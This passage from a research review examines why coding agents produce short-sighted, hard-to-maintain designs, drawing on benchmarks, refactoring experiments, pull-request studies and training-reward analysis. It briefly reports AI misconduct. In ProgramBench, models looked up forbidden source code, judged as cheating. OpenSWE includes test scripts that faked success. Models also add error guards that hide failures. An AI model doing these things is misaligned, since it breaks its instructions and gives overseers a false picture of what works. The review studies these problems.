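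The table reports separately whether the code passes the new task's tests and whether it also passes the tests from all earlier tasks in the sequence.

| Later tasks included | Pairs | New tests pass: difference | All tests pass: on developers' code | All tests pass: on agent's code | All tests pass: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
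| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| The same, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Agents solved new tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when building on their own code, and 14.0 points less often when that earlier code also had to keep working. The loss appeared with all ten combinations of system and model, but almost all of it came from the two thirds of cases in which the agent started from code that was already failing earlier tests.

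The larger figure partly reflects failures carried over from the first tasks. The agents had solved only about 43 percent of those tasks on average, so more than half of the second tasks began with faulty code. In those cases, an agent could meet the stricter standard only by repairing a fault it hadn't been told about, in behaviour whose tests it couldn't see. The 7.6-point loss on the new tests alone is better evidence that inherited faults make later work harder.

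For example, in `python_unidiff`, one of the projects, the first task asked for a function that reads a set of code changes from a string. The agent split the string into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, so its code failed the hidden tests. The next task asked for the main constructor to accept strings too. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own, it found its earlier line-splitting code, reused the approach and failed for the same reason.

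Once the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind lies mainly in failing tests, not in code that is harder to maintain. In the 619 cleanest pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the stricter outcome runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, which they take to rule out a loss of more than half a point. For the new tests alone, however, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so the data don't rule out a loss of three points.

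### How far the clean subset can be trusted

The projects in SWE-Maintain may be too small for architecture to matter. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python in 14 modules, and the developers' median patch changes 17 lines in one file. An agent can read almost all of a project that size before it starts. Good architecture lets a programmer work without understanding the whole system, so it helps little when the system is small enough to understand as a whole. Three tasks also leave little time for shortcuts to build up, and 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier ones.

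*Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) points out another weakness of the clean subset, which is that projects weren't assigned to it at random. A pair belongs to it because the agent did well on the earlier tasks. In the table, agents starting from the developers' code met the stricter standard in 54.3 percent of the clean cases and 23.7 percent of the others, so the clean cases are easier. An awkward design may do less harm on an easy task. The comparison within the subset is fair, but it doesn't show what would happen in the harder cases if somebody repaired the failing tests and left the agent's design as it was.

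At least one case in the benchmark does look like a design problem. In `parse_crontab`, a small library for reading job schedules, the first task was to make the code work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the module contained new code that used `xrange` elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because the name didn't exist. The case is somewhat artificial because the developers had written that new code for their own version of the module, but the agent still hadn't fixed the underlying problem.

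Pan and colleagues also tested whether properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and the number of other parts that depend on it, could predict such failures. None did, but there were only 36 such failures to analyze. Earlier changes helped most when they touched the functions that the next task needed.

CodeThread's result conflicts with this one. Its agents also inherited code that passed all earlier tests, yet they lost about 5.5 points on a similarly strict outcome. The two experiments used different models, and CodeThread's later tasks often involve much larger changes. Its later task also concerns the functions that the agent rewrote, so any harm from the agent's code should be more visible than in SWE-Maintain, where only 61 percent of later tasks change a file that the developers had changed earlier in the sequence. Untested behaviour could also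 explain the conflict, because code in both experiments could pass the tests and still be wrong, and CodeThread's projects may have more untested behaviour for an agent to alter. Neither experiment gave an agent a large system to design and then measured how well the design held up.

### Cleaning up the code and repeating the change

If bad design makes later changes harder, improving the design should make them easier. Researchers can test this without comparing humans and agents.

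Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin at Microsoft had agents build a small Python package for handling casework, one feature at a time. After ten features, the researchers gave the agents a change request they had held back until then. In some runs the agent only added features, while in others it also had a session after each feature to remove duplication, simplify complex functions, add tests and write a short design note. The researchers decided in advance which runs got these sessions, so the agent's earlier success did not affect the choice. They completed 315 runs across five ways of working, using three recent models, GPT 6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

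The clean-up did what it was supposed to do to the code. None of the 63 cleaned packages had a function with a complexity above 10. But the held-back change didn't become reliably easier or cheaper:

| Model | Change succeeded, features only | Change succeeded, with clean-up | Average cost of the change, features only | Average cost of the change, with clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 11.1 credits | 12.1 credits |
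| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 27.1 credits | 30.8 credits |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 19 of 21 | 17 of 21, one unclear | 39.3 credits | 38.5 credits |

Building the ten features cost roughly twice as much with the clean-up sessions. This is a poor return, but there was little to clean up. Even in the runs without clean-up, on average at most 3.4 percent of functions had a complexity above 10. The package was also a single small task, with only one later change request that the clean-up could have made easier.

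The package had a restricted view for contractors, who could look at cases but not change them. In Gemini's failing runs, the view typically blocked a list of known methods for changing data and allowed everything else. When the change request introduced new methods for changing data, contractors could use them. A view that permitted only known reading methods would have blocked them. This design decision clearly caused a problem later, but a complexity score can't detect it. Gemini succeeded 16 times out of 21 when the extra session was a review in which the agent could write notes but not edit code. That is one comparison among many, and the researchers didn't trace what in the reviews made the difference.

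Only one of the 315 runs ended with an unfixed regression, whereas failures accumulated in SWE-Maintain. The agents here could run the accepted tests but not edit them, and the system discarded any feature that failed. These protections probably explain much of the difference, although every run had them, so there was no comparison without them. If so, simple safeguards can prevent much of the damage that SWE-Maintain measures, even if the design doesn't improve.

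A much larger and messier codebase gave a different result. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an application of about 150,000 lines that agents had written almost without human review. All its database access was in one file of 17,155 lines. The developer planned a series of refactorings with Claude and chose one representative change, a new component with three database methods. A fresh agent made that change before the refactoring and after each step, and the developer discarded the agent's code each time.

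| Stage | Lines in database layer | Lines in largest file | Input tokens for the change | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 | 1,705 | 342 |
| After removing duplication (step 6) | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 | 2,036 | 1,353 |
| After moving out test code (step 14) | 16,553 | 7,225 | 107,205 | 2,453 | 523 |
| After the final split (step 15) | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 | 2,113 | 454 |

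The agent had to read 83 percent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), while the number it wrote hardly changed. The total amount of code also stayed almost the same, so the reduction came from being able to find the relevant part without reading the rest, as expected from Parnas's principle of information hiding. Removing duplication did not reduce the reading by itself, although the developer believes it prepared the code for the later split.

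The refactoring saved about 40 cents per change. It used at most five million tokens, so it would pay for itself within about 38 similar changes if all tokens cost the same. The change didn't get faster, but a growing build cache was slowing down the tests. The figures come from a single run per step, and the token counts are estimates based on how many characters the agent reported reading. The developer also didn't report whether the changes were equally good. Even so, a fall from 159,564 to 27,360 tokens is too large to dismiss as noise, and it occurred in the kind of overgrown file that SWE-Maintain's projects are mostly too small to contain.

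*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) sets up a controlled test of this idea, with 33 tasks on pairs of projects that have the same behaviour, tests and dependencies but differ in how clean the code is. Sonar's *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage* reports that on messier code, agents go back and re-read more and take longer to make their first edit. Sonar makes the code-analysis tool SonarQube, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The projects in each pair also share the same architecture, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of large design decisions.

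### Agents' code in real projects

Real projects are bigger and last longer than any of these experiments, but nobody does the same task twice in them. Researchers instead follow pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept, or merge. They compare what later happens to changes written by agents and by humans.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five agents, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and looked for later bug fixes in the same project that changed one of the same files within 30 days. They found a possible fix for 22.9 percent of the agents' pull requests, but such fixes don't always correct the original change. Human annotators or a language-model judge confirmed a direct fix of what the pull request had introduced in only 4.5 percent. In a comparison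 restricted to the same period, the confirmed rates were 3.68 percent for agents and 2.34 percent for humans. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for humans', with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

The difference is real but small in absolute terms, at a little over one extra fix per hundred changes. The same agent also wrote the fix in about 70 percent of cases. Agents and humans may work on different kinds of tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

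In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) tracked changes by the same five agents for 90 days after they were merged and found larger differences between agents than between agents and humans. By his measure, projects reverted, or undid, 6.1 percent of Codex's changes, 14.5 percent of Devin's and 11.5 percent of humans'. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Relative to the size of the change, files that agents changed needed no more follow-up commits than files that humans changed, and files that Claude Code and Copilot changed needed fewer.

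These revert rates are rough. Kraishan searched for commits that mention a revert and touch the most heavily changed file, so the count may include reverts of someone else's work on the same file. Most of the Codex changes also come from projects outside the group he used for the human baseline, so Codex's low rate could reflect the projects that use it or the tasks people give it. Both studies cover changes from December 2024 to July 2025, when the agents were far weaker than they are now.

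More recently, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, recording whether a later commit changed or removed each line and what that commit was for. Agents' lines were about as likely to be changed or removed as human lines. But corrective commits changed or removed agents' lines at a 49 percent higher rate than human lines (with a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 112 percent). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the agents' lines and 2.7 percent of the human lines.

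When a project's share of agent-written code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8 percent higher, including for commits by human developers. Projects that merged more changes without review tended to have more trouble with agents' code. The study was observational, so careless management could have caused both the unreviewed merges and the trouble.

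This doesn't show that the agents' designs were worse. Agents' lines were not significantly more likely than human lines to be refactored, and the estimate suggests they were less likely. That could mean the code was well organised, or that nobody got round to reorganising it. Bug fixes are also easy to find in a project's history, while the extra hours a developer spends adding a feature to an awkward design leave no comparable record.

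## Finding out why models choose quick fixes over better designs

The right remedy for short-sighted design depends on its cause. If the reward causes it, trainers need a different reward. If agents can't find the code they ought to reuse, a better search tool would help more, and if they design badly because nobody told them about later requirements, a longer task description might be enough.

### A single task and a pass/fail reward

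Suppose a quick design for the exporter takes 2 hours now and 3 hours for each later change, while a careful one takes 6 hours now and 1 hour for each later change. After $n$ changes, the total costs in hours are

$$\text{quick} = 2 + 3n \qquad \text{careful} = 6 + n$$

The careful design takes 4 hours more at the start but saves 2 hours on every change, so after two changes each design has taken 8 hours in total. After five changes, the quick design has taken 17 hours and the careful one 11.

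A standard training episode ends at $n = 0$, when both designs pass the tests and the quick one is 4 hours ahead. Both earn a reward of 1, so a pure pass/fail reward neither teaches a model to take shortcuts nor corrects a model that already takes them.

Many rewards also include a penalty for long runs, which gives the quick design a higher score. Even a tiny penalty can matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If all ten attempts at the Excel task pass, the five that add a special case might earn 1.00, and the five that reorganise the exporter might earn 0.99 because they took longer. The average is then 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the quick attempts get an advantage of +1 and the careful ones get −1. These advantages would be the same if the careful attempts had failed.

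Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model the company trained for its code editor, gives this kind of distortion as the reason for leaving out the division. Cursor does penalise effort, though, by the formula

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, going from 3 units of effort to 8 raises the penalty from 2 to 4, while going from 99 to 104 adds only about 0.5. Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests and more thought on hard ones. But adding a format to a small exporter is an easy request, so extra effort on its design is expensive there. Cursor also rewards coding style, which may offset some of this.

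The risk of breaking something can favour the quick fix, just as a length penalty can. If the special case passes in 90 percent of attempts and the reorganisation in 80 percent, because it touches CSV code that already works, the average rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a training run in which an attempt that meets all 12 new requirements but breaks one of 100 old tests earns nothing. This rule is a sensible way to prevent regressions, but it also makes working code risky to reorganise.

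### What people who train models say

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has stated the reward explanation most directly. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) write that with only correctness rewards, such as unit tests, models "aren't incentivized to write high-quality code". They say this leads to what users call AI slop, meaning overly verbose code with too many try-catch blocks, which intercept errors. They added graders for code quality when training their own model. The training was relatively small in scale, and they expected a much stronger effect on quality in later models. Their announcement contains no measurements of code quality, so it offers an informed explanation but doesn't test it.

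Tests remain attractive because they are easy to run and reliable. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) argues that most coding tasks suit RL based on test results, since running the code against unit tests verifies it directly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a test reward is faithful only if passing means the agent achieved the task's true intent. A reward from tests alone doesn't meet that standard when the person who set the task also wanted code that is easy to extend.

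Some of the complaints concern error handling. Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, joked in a post that RL had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that stop a program when something goes wrong. The forum post *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* describes a function that should fetch a number from a database but returns 0 if the query fails. This makes the program less likely to crash in a test, but the rest of the code can't tell a real zero from a failure. CodeThread found a similar habit that did help predict which later changes would fail.

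Other forum users attribute the problem to models never having to maintain their own code in training. They predict that code will become much cleaner once models have to build on what they wrote earlier. They are right that the standard training loop doesn't make models maintain their code. Their prediction is harder to judge, because a model can have bad coding habits for other reasons too.

### Looking for a before-and-after comparison

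The obvious experiment is to compare the same model's designs before and after RL that rewards only passing tests, but no published study appears to have done this. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and found only 70 that measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they were trying to improve. Kadam names two features of training that could make code verbose. Models trained to imitate human ratings tend to favour longer answers, and GRPO in its usual form lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. But nobody had directly studied how either affects code quality.

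Mehta and colleagues come close. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model, with RL on 1,700 tasks. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 60.1 to 64.8 percent, and its median run on a benchmark called DeepSWE (unrelated to the model of that name) fell from 150 steps to 98. They also read pairs of runs, one from the original model and one from the trained model, on tasks that only the trained model solved. In one pair, the original model's code had the right architecture but put two functions outside the object they belonged to, and 16 of 137 tests failed, while the trained model put the functions in the right place. In another, the original model deleted two parts of a website that it was supposed to preserve, while the trained model first noted what had to stay.

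These habits are useful, and they suggest that a reward can change how a model works as well as how often it succeeds. But the comparison includes no measure of design, and the drop in steps can't be used to judge it, because shorter runs can come from either better planning or shortcuts. RL can also make runs longer. During the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next, the average number of turns rose from 50 to 130.

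A rougher comparison is possible with numbers from SlopCodeBench. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and Orlanski and colleagues tested both.

| Model | Core tests solved (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.8 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Composer 2 | 52.6 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Composer 2 was much better than Kimi K2.5 at getting the main behaviour right, and its code was about as eroded and verbose. If RL seriously damaged design, some of the damage should probably be visible here. But Cursor also trained the model on a large amount of additional code before RL, and its style rewards could have hidden any damage. The released Kimi K2.5 had probably been through RL already, so this isn't a comparison with a model that had no RL.

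Kadam also found that among thirteen current models, the more capable ones tended to write more maintainable code. This is evidence against the idea that training makes designs steadily worse, although the companies that make the strongest models may also do more to train for quality.

The claim that test-only RL causes short-sighted design therefore rests on inference. The argument from incentives is good, and people with direct experience of training believe it, but it has not been tested in an experiment, though one would not be hard to run. Mehta and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, so anyone with access to the adapter could run the model through SlopCodeBench with and without it, using the same prompt. A third version, trained on the same tasks with a reward that includes later changes, would show whether the reward can also improve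 design.

### Habits from public code

Models may also write short-sighted code because they learned from a lot of it. A code smell is a pattern, such as a very long function or commented-out code, that often points to a deeper problem. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) reports many smells both in a standard training dataset and in 3,000 functions that three models wrote. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) finds that smells in models' code correlate highly with smells in human code, and suggests that the training data is the cause.

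A correlation like that could also arise if some tasks lead to more smells whoever does them. Imitation also can't easily explain why the agents' code is so much worse than the human average. Of the 473 human projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured, only 18 were more verbose than the agents' average. For imitation to explain the gap, the agents would have to be imitating unusually bad public code, or the smells would have to build up faster when an agent extends its own code.

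Both the training data and the reward could contribute. Models could learn the habit of choosing quick fixes from public code, and a reward that gives both designs the same score would not correct it. To separate the two causes, researchers could train one model on the original code and another on a cleaned version, as *Clean Code, Better Models* proposes, then give both the same RL training. If cleaning helps before RL but the benefit disappears afterwards, the reward is the bigger problem.

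### Failing to find existing code

An agent can only reuse a function if it knows the function exists, and functions are hard to find in a large repository. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* compares agents with and without code search tools across 1,281 runs. In projects with 400,000 to 2 million lines, the tools raised the average score by 0.259, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. In smaller projects, they lowered it by 0.080. In one refactoring task, an agent without the tools changed only 2 of the 7 files that needed changing. Sourcegraph sells code search, and its scores measure task success rather than design, but an incomplete refactoring is also a design problem.

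Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested more directly whether finding existing code is enough for an agent to reuse it. They gave agents 75 sequences of five tasks in established Python libraries. Agents started each task in a fresh session, with their own code from earlier tasks in place. Each reference solution called functions both from the library and from the earlier tasks, and the researchers recorded which of these functions an agent read and which it called.

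Agents read at least 98.9 percent of their own earlier functions but called only 67 to 86 percent of them, depending on the model and framework. (A function counted as read if the agent saw a single line of its body, so the first figure can overstate how much they read.) By the fifth task, half of the sequences contained a rewritten version of an existing function. Failure to find code was a bigger problem with the library's own functions, where the share that agents read fell from 83.6 percent in the first task to 35.4 percent in the last.

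Ma and colleagues then varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, learned about its earlier work from the task description.

| Information about earlier functions | Own functions reused (%) | Tests passed (%) | Sequences with rewritten functions by task five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 72.4 | 89.3 |
| List of names and what they do | 67.8 | 71.9 | 69.3 |
| Complete source code | 29.2 | 70.2 | 94.7 |

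A short list of functions more than doubled reuse, while the full source code didn't help, so the problem isn't just missing information. But only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, and that encouragement may account for most of the improvement. Testing each kind of information with and without the encouragement would settle this. However, the model also explored less when given the list, and it reused a smaller share of the library's functions, 50.5 percent instead of 58.9.

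Sourcegraph's results and these probably apply to different situations. A full map of the code might well improve an agent's design in a project of a million lines, but it adds much less when the agent wrote the program itself and has just read it.

### Vague instructions

Perhaps agents write short-sighted code because nobody asks for anything else. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, show how much one sentence can change. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix. If $C$ is the buggy code, $G$ the smallest fix, $M$ the model's version and $d$ the edit distance between two versions, scaled to their length, then the excess is

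$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

With a plain request to fix the function, the average excess was 0.195. When the request also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell to 0.131 and the added complexity fell by about a quarter. The models also solved slightly more of the tasks. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings.

The study also shows that models don't always choose the smallest change that works. In one case, a function needed a change to one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly checks and conversions that no test required. A pass/fail reward could explain this as well as it explains a hasty special case, because needless checks rarely cause a test to fail and sometimes prevent a failure. We therefore can't predict from the reward alone which of the two a model will write.

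Zhu and colleagues asked for something specific, and general requests for quality seem to do less. In Kadam's own experiments, general requests increased the number of issues a code analyser found and hardly changed complexity. On SlopCodeBench, more detailed design instructions made code cleaner from the start but mostly didn't stop the decay. If vague instructions were the whole explanation, repeating a clear request at every step should have stopped the decay.

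### Not knowing what comes next

An agent at the first checkpoint of SlopCodeBench's code-search problem cannot know that later checkpoints will add other languages. A design that looks short-sighted afterwards may have been reasonable at the time.

To test this, researchers could tell some agents at the first checkpoint what later ones will require, while keeping the first checkpoint's tests the same. If those agents build a separate parser for each language, the other agents put everything in one loop because they lacked information. If the informed agents still use one loop, something else is the cause. Researchers should also tell a third group to expect changes that never come, to measure how much unnecessary structure agents build when the prediction is wrong.

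Missing information can't explain everything. Opus 4.7 didn't need a forecast to see that the repeated branches in `forge` called for a shared helper.

### Lack of design skill

jiahanxie353 argues that the problem goes deeper. Models see a limited amount of text at once, pay most attention to what is nearby, and learn by predicting the next token, none of which encourages planning a whole system. The last point is weaker for agents that have been through RL, since the reward depends on the result of the entire run.

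Some evidence suggests that agents can carry out better designs than they choose. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes a programmer's work on a code parser, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent kept adding crude rules, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. Even when it had identified the root cause of a bug, it often said a proper fix was a lot of work and chose the simplest fix instead. But once the programmer outlined a better approach, the agent implemented it well. This is one person's experience with an older model, and carrying out a design is easier than thinking of it.

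The difference matters for RL, which can only reinforce designs that a model sometimes produces. Suppose 2 percent of attempts reorganise the exporter sensibly. A group of ten attempts then has about an 82 percent chance ($0.98^{10}$) of containing no good design, in which case even a perfect reward has none to reinforce. It would therefore be worth sampling a few hundred attempts at the same task before training and counting how many contain a good design. If the model almost never produces one, it needs examples or hints first, but if it does so fairly often and usually picks something else, changing the reward may be enough.

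### When the quick fix is right

Programmers have a slogan against designing too far ahead, "you aren't gonna need it". The argument is that most predicted changes never come, and those that do often differ from the prediction, so the structure built for them makes the program harder to read for no benefit.

In the exporter example, suppose a programmer predicts four changes, each with a 25 percent chance of happening. On average one will happen, so the quick design takes 5 hours and the careful one 7. The careful design saves time only if more than half of the predicted changes happen, so if most don't, the quick design is the better choice here.

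*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* reports a result for agents' code that passed all earlier tests, but that result covers at most two later changes. The designs in the example tie at two changes, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

Small changes can also be easier to review. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, three experienced programmers compared pairs of working fixes. In almost every pair where a majority agreed, they found the smaller edit easier to review. The study covers only local bugs, where reorganising the code has little benefit, but it still gives trainers a good reason to reward short changes. Cursor lists succinctness among the things it rewards.

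A programmer can also begin with the quick design and improve it when the need becomes clear. Suppose the first change takes 3 hours, and the programmer then spends 5 hours reorganising the exporter so that each later change takes 1. After five changes the total is 2 + 3 + 5 + 4 = 14 hours, 3 more than with the careful design but 3 less than without reorganising. If no change comes, the total is only 2 hours.

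This suggests that the agents' main mistake may be adding to the quick first version even after the second and third changes have shown where its design is wrong, rather than writing it quickly in the first place. Single-task training doesn't reward them for redesigning it, because the episode ends before a redesign could save any work.

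## Building training tasks in which software must change

Training can reward an agent for improving its design only if the episode continues long enough for the improvement to pay off. With the figures from the previous section, reorganising the exporter after the first change brings the total for $n$ changes to $9 + n$ hours, compared with $2 + 3n$ for keeping the quick design. Reorganising comes out ahead when

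$$9 + n < 2 + 3n, \quad \text{or} \quad n > 3.5$$

On these figures, an episode needs at least four changes after the first version.

A task in which software must change needs a first version, a series of later requirements, and tests for each requirement. Builders can take these from real commit histories, write them by hand, have a language model write them, or ask the agent to reproduce an existing program.

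### Commit histories

Real projects contain changes that somebody wanted, with working code and usually some tests. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 environments built from such changes in 12,800 Python projects. The researchers kept only projects with at least five GitHub stars, and only pull requests that had a linked issue with a description and changed more than tests. Agents then tried to turn about 572,000 pull requests into working environments and succeeded with about 8 percent. Besides the usual fail-to-pass check, the researchers had another agent read the logs to catch test scripts that faked a success.

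The work took 64 machines about two weeks and cost $891,000, or roughly $20 per environment. Many of the environments were useless for training, either because the issue named the file and the exact text to change or because the developers' fix didn't solve the problem the issue described. The researchers therefore had a model attempt every task four times and kept the tasks it solved once or twice. This cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments, for a total cost of around $160 each.

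They then trained two older open models to imitate about 13,000 successful runs. The models scored 62.4 and 66.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2 and 63.4 percent after training on an earlier collection, SWE-rebench. Scores were still rising when the data ran out. The same environments would also work for RL.

Each OpenSWE task is a single pull request, and no task continues from the agent's earlier code. OpenSWE has about 3.5 tasks per project, so a builder could try to chain some of them, but would have to check that the changes still work in sequence. Requiring a linked issue also excludes many changes. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E-Gym, a collection that avoids this requirement by pairing tests with synthesized issue descriptions.

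Chaining tasks together is harder. For SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues grouped commits into milestones instead of using whole releases, because a release combines hundreds of commits and makes it hard to see which depended on which. But this grouping changes the order in which commits are applied, which often breaks the build. When two commits conflicted, an agent added the missing dependency or moved a commit to another milestone. Even with human experts guiding it at key points, the process recovered only 87.1 percent of the tests on average.

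A builder can avoid some of these problems by resetting the code after each step. In SWE-Chain-Evo, a benchmark from *EvoArena* (2026), the milestones come in order, and each starts from the developers' code. One bad patch therefore can't ruin the rest of the sequence. But the agent's design also has no effect on later tasks, so resetting the code doesn't help with training for design.

Another drawback of commit histories is that a model may have seen later versions of the project in its training data. If the project eventually added an Excel export, the model could use its memory of that change to prepare for it, without having to predict which changes are likely.

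### Requirements written by people or models

Writing requirements by hand gives the builder the most control over which early decisions will matter later. It also keeps the answers out of the training data as long as nobody publishes them. But SlopCodeBench has only 36 problems, while the training runs described earlier used thousands of tasks.

Models can write requirements much faster. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, started with short Python problems from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o draft four kinds of change for them:

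- an extension that builds on the existing function
- a change to the interface, such as different parameters or a different return type
- a switch to another data structure
- required handling of particular errors

GPT-4o also wrote a solution and tests for each change. The researchers ran each solution against its tests, and experts corrected the failures until everything passed. The resulting benchmark, MaintainBench, has over 500 problems.

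To measure how maintainable a first version $C_0$ is, they define the expected cost $M$ of all later changes, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes distant changes count less:

$$M(C_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i \, M(C_i \to C_{i+1})\right]$$

In practice they measure only the first change, which a fixed model makes, and average the results over several possible changes. This takes little compute, but it can't show whether an agent would reorganise its code after a third or fourth change exposes a problem.

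Wang and colleagues also built a system of several agents that plans modules before writing any code. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the system made the later change successfully in at least one of five attempts on 50.5 percent of the medium-difficulty problems, compared with 35.5 percent for the model alone. Without the agent that debugs the first version, the figure fell to 40.0 percent, so much of the gain may come from starting with more correct code rather than from better design.

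Models can write training tasks at a much larger scale when the tasks are checked automatically. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had a model write 36,000 repair tasks for real projects, aimed at the mistakes it had made in earlier attempts. They kept a task only if it was well formed, referred to code that exists, ran reliably, and had tests that distinguished a broken program from a repaired one. Each repair is a separate task. The same checks could apply to every step of a longer sequence, but they don't test whether design matters in that sequence.

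### Reproducing existing programs

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) propose replication training, which draws tasks from existing software. The model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like a reference implementation. They estimate that using as much computing power for RL as for a leading model's initial training would require tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work, compared with about six years for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. Nobody could write enough tasks by hand, but existing software is plentiful.

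The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They concede that good tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely need to copy software exactly.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the AI evaluator METR, an agent must write a program that produces exactly the same output as an existing one. The agent can run the original program but can't read its code. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. Its program must also match the original on hidden tests, which make up 34 percent of the total on average.

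Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced `gotree`, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best reproductions of `gotree` failed one of 2,001 tests. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In the overall results from mid-2026, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

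Agents in these tasks are free to choose any design, but the score depends only on the output. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) examined the code agents write under these conditions. Agents had to reproduce 200 programs, from small tools to the database SQLite, and could use any programming language. Among solutions that passed at least 75 percent of the tests, the median had 3 files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines for the median original. Solutions from the four models examined more closely had at most 29 percent as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer on average.

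Some of this difference is harmless. Agents often chose Python, which tends to need fewer lines, and a solution that fails a quarter of the tests may lack some features. The models hadn't been through replication training, so the study doesn't show the effects of that training. But the results show that an agent can score well while putting nearly all its code in a few files.

Replication may still reward some organisation, since an agent that works on a program for days has to find and fix its own mistakes. But the required behaviour never changes, the agent can observe all of it from the start, and its code only has to stay workable until the final test.

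A task could introduce change by using successive releases of a program. The agent would reproduce version 1.0, then receive the program and documentation for version 1.1 and extend its own code to match. Each release would supply the expected output for the new tests, so nobody would have to write it by hand. This would keep the main advantage of replication while making the agent's first design affect how hard its code is to extend.

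Memorisation is a problem here too, because most of these programs are open source. Epoch AI found that models reproduced some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did seem to remember, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the results. Internet access is a more obvious risk. When Yang and colleagues allowed it, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks for three of the four models tested. In most of these cases, the model had looked up the source code, which the instructions had forbidden.

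The largest related collection is RepoFactory, from *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), with 10,159 tasks in which an agent rebuilds a whole Python project from a written specification. It excludes projects with 40,000 lines or more and any that need external services, a graphical interface or special hardware. The hidden tests come from the original project and import its functions by name, so the agent also gets a list of the public interfaces it must provide. The agent can therefore choose the project's internal structure but not design its API, and it never has to change the project after building it.

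An agent then revises each task, including the original code, to raise the score

$$Q = A \cdot C \cdot S, \qquad C = \frac{R}{N^2}$$

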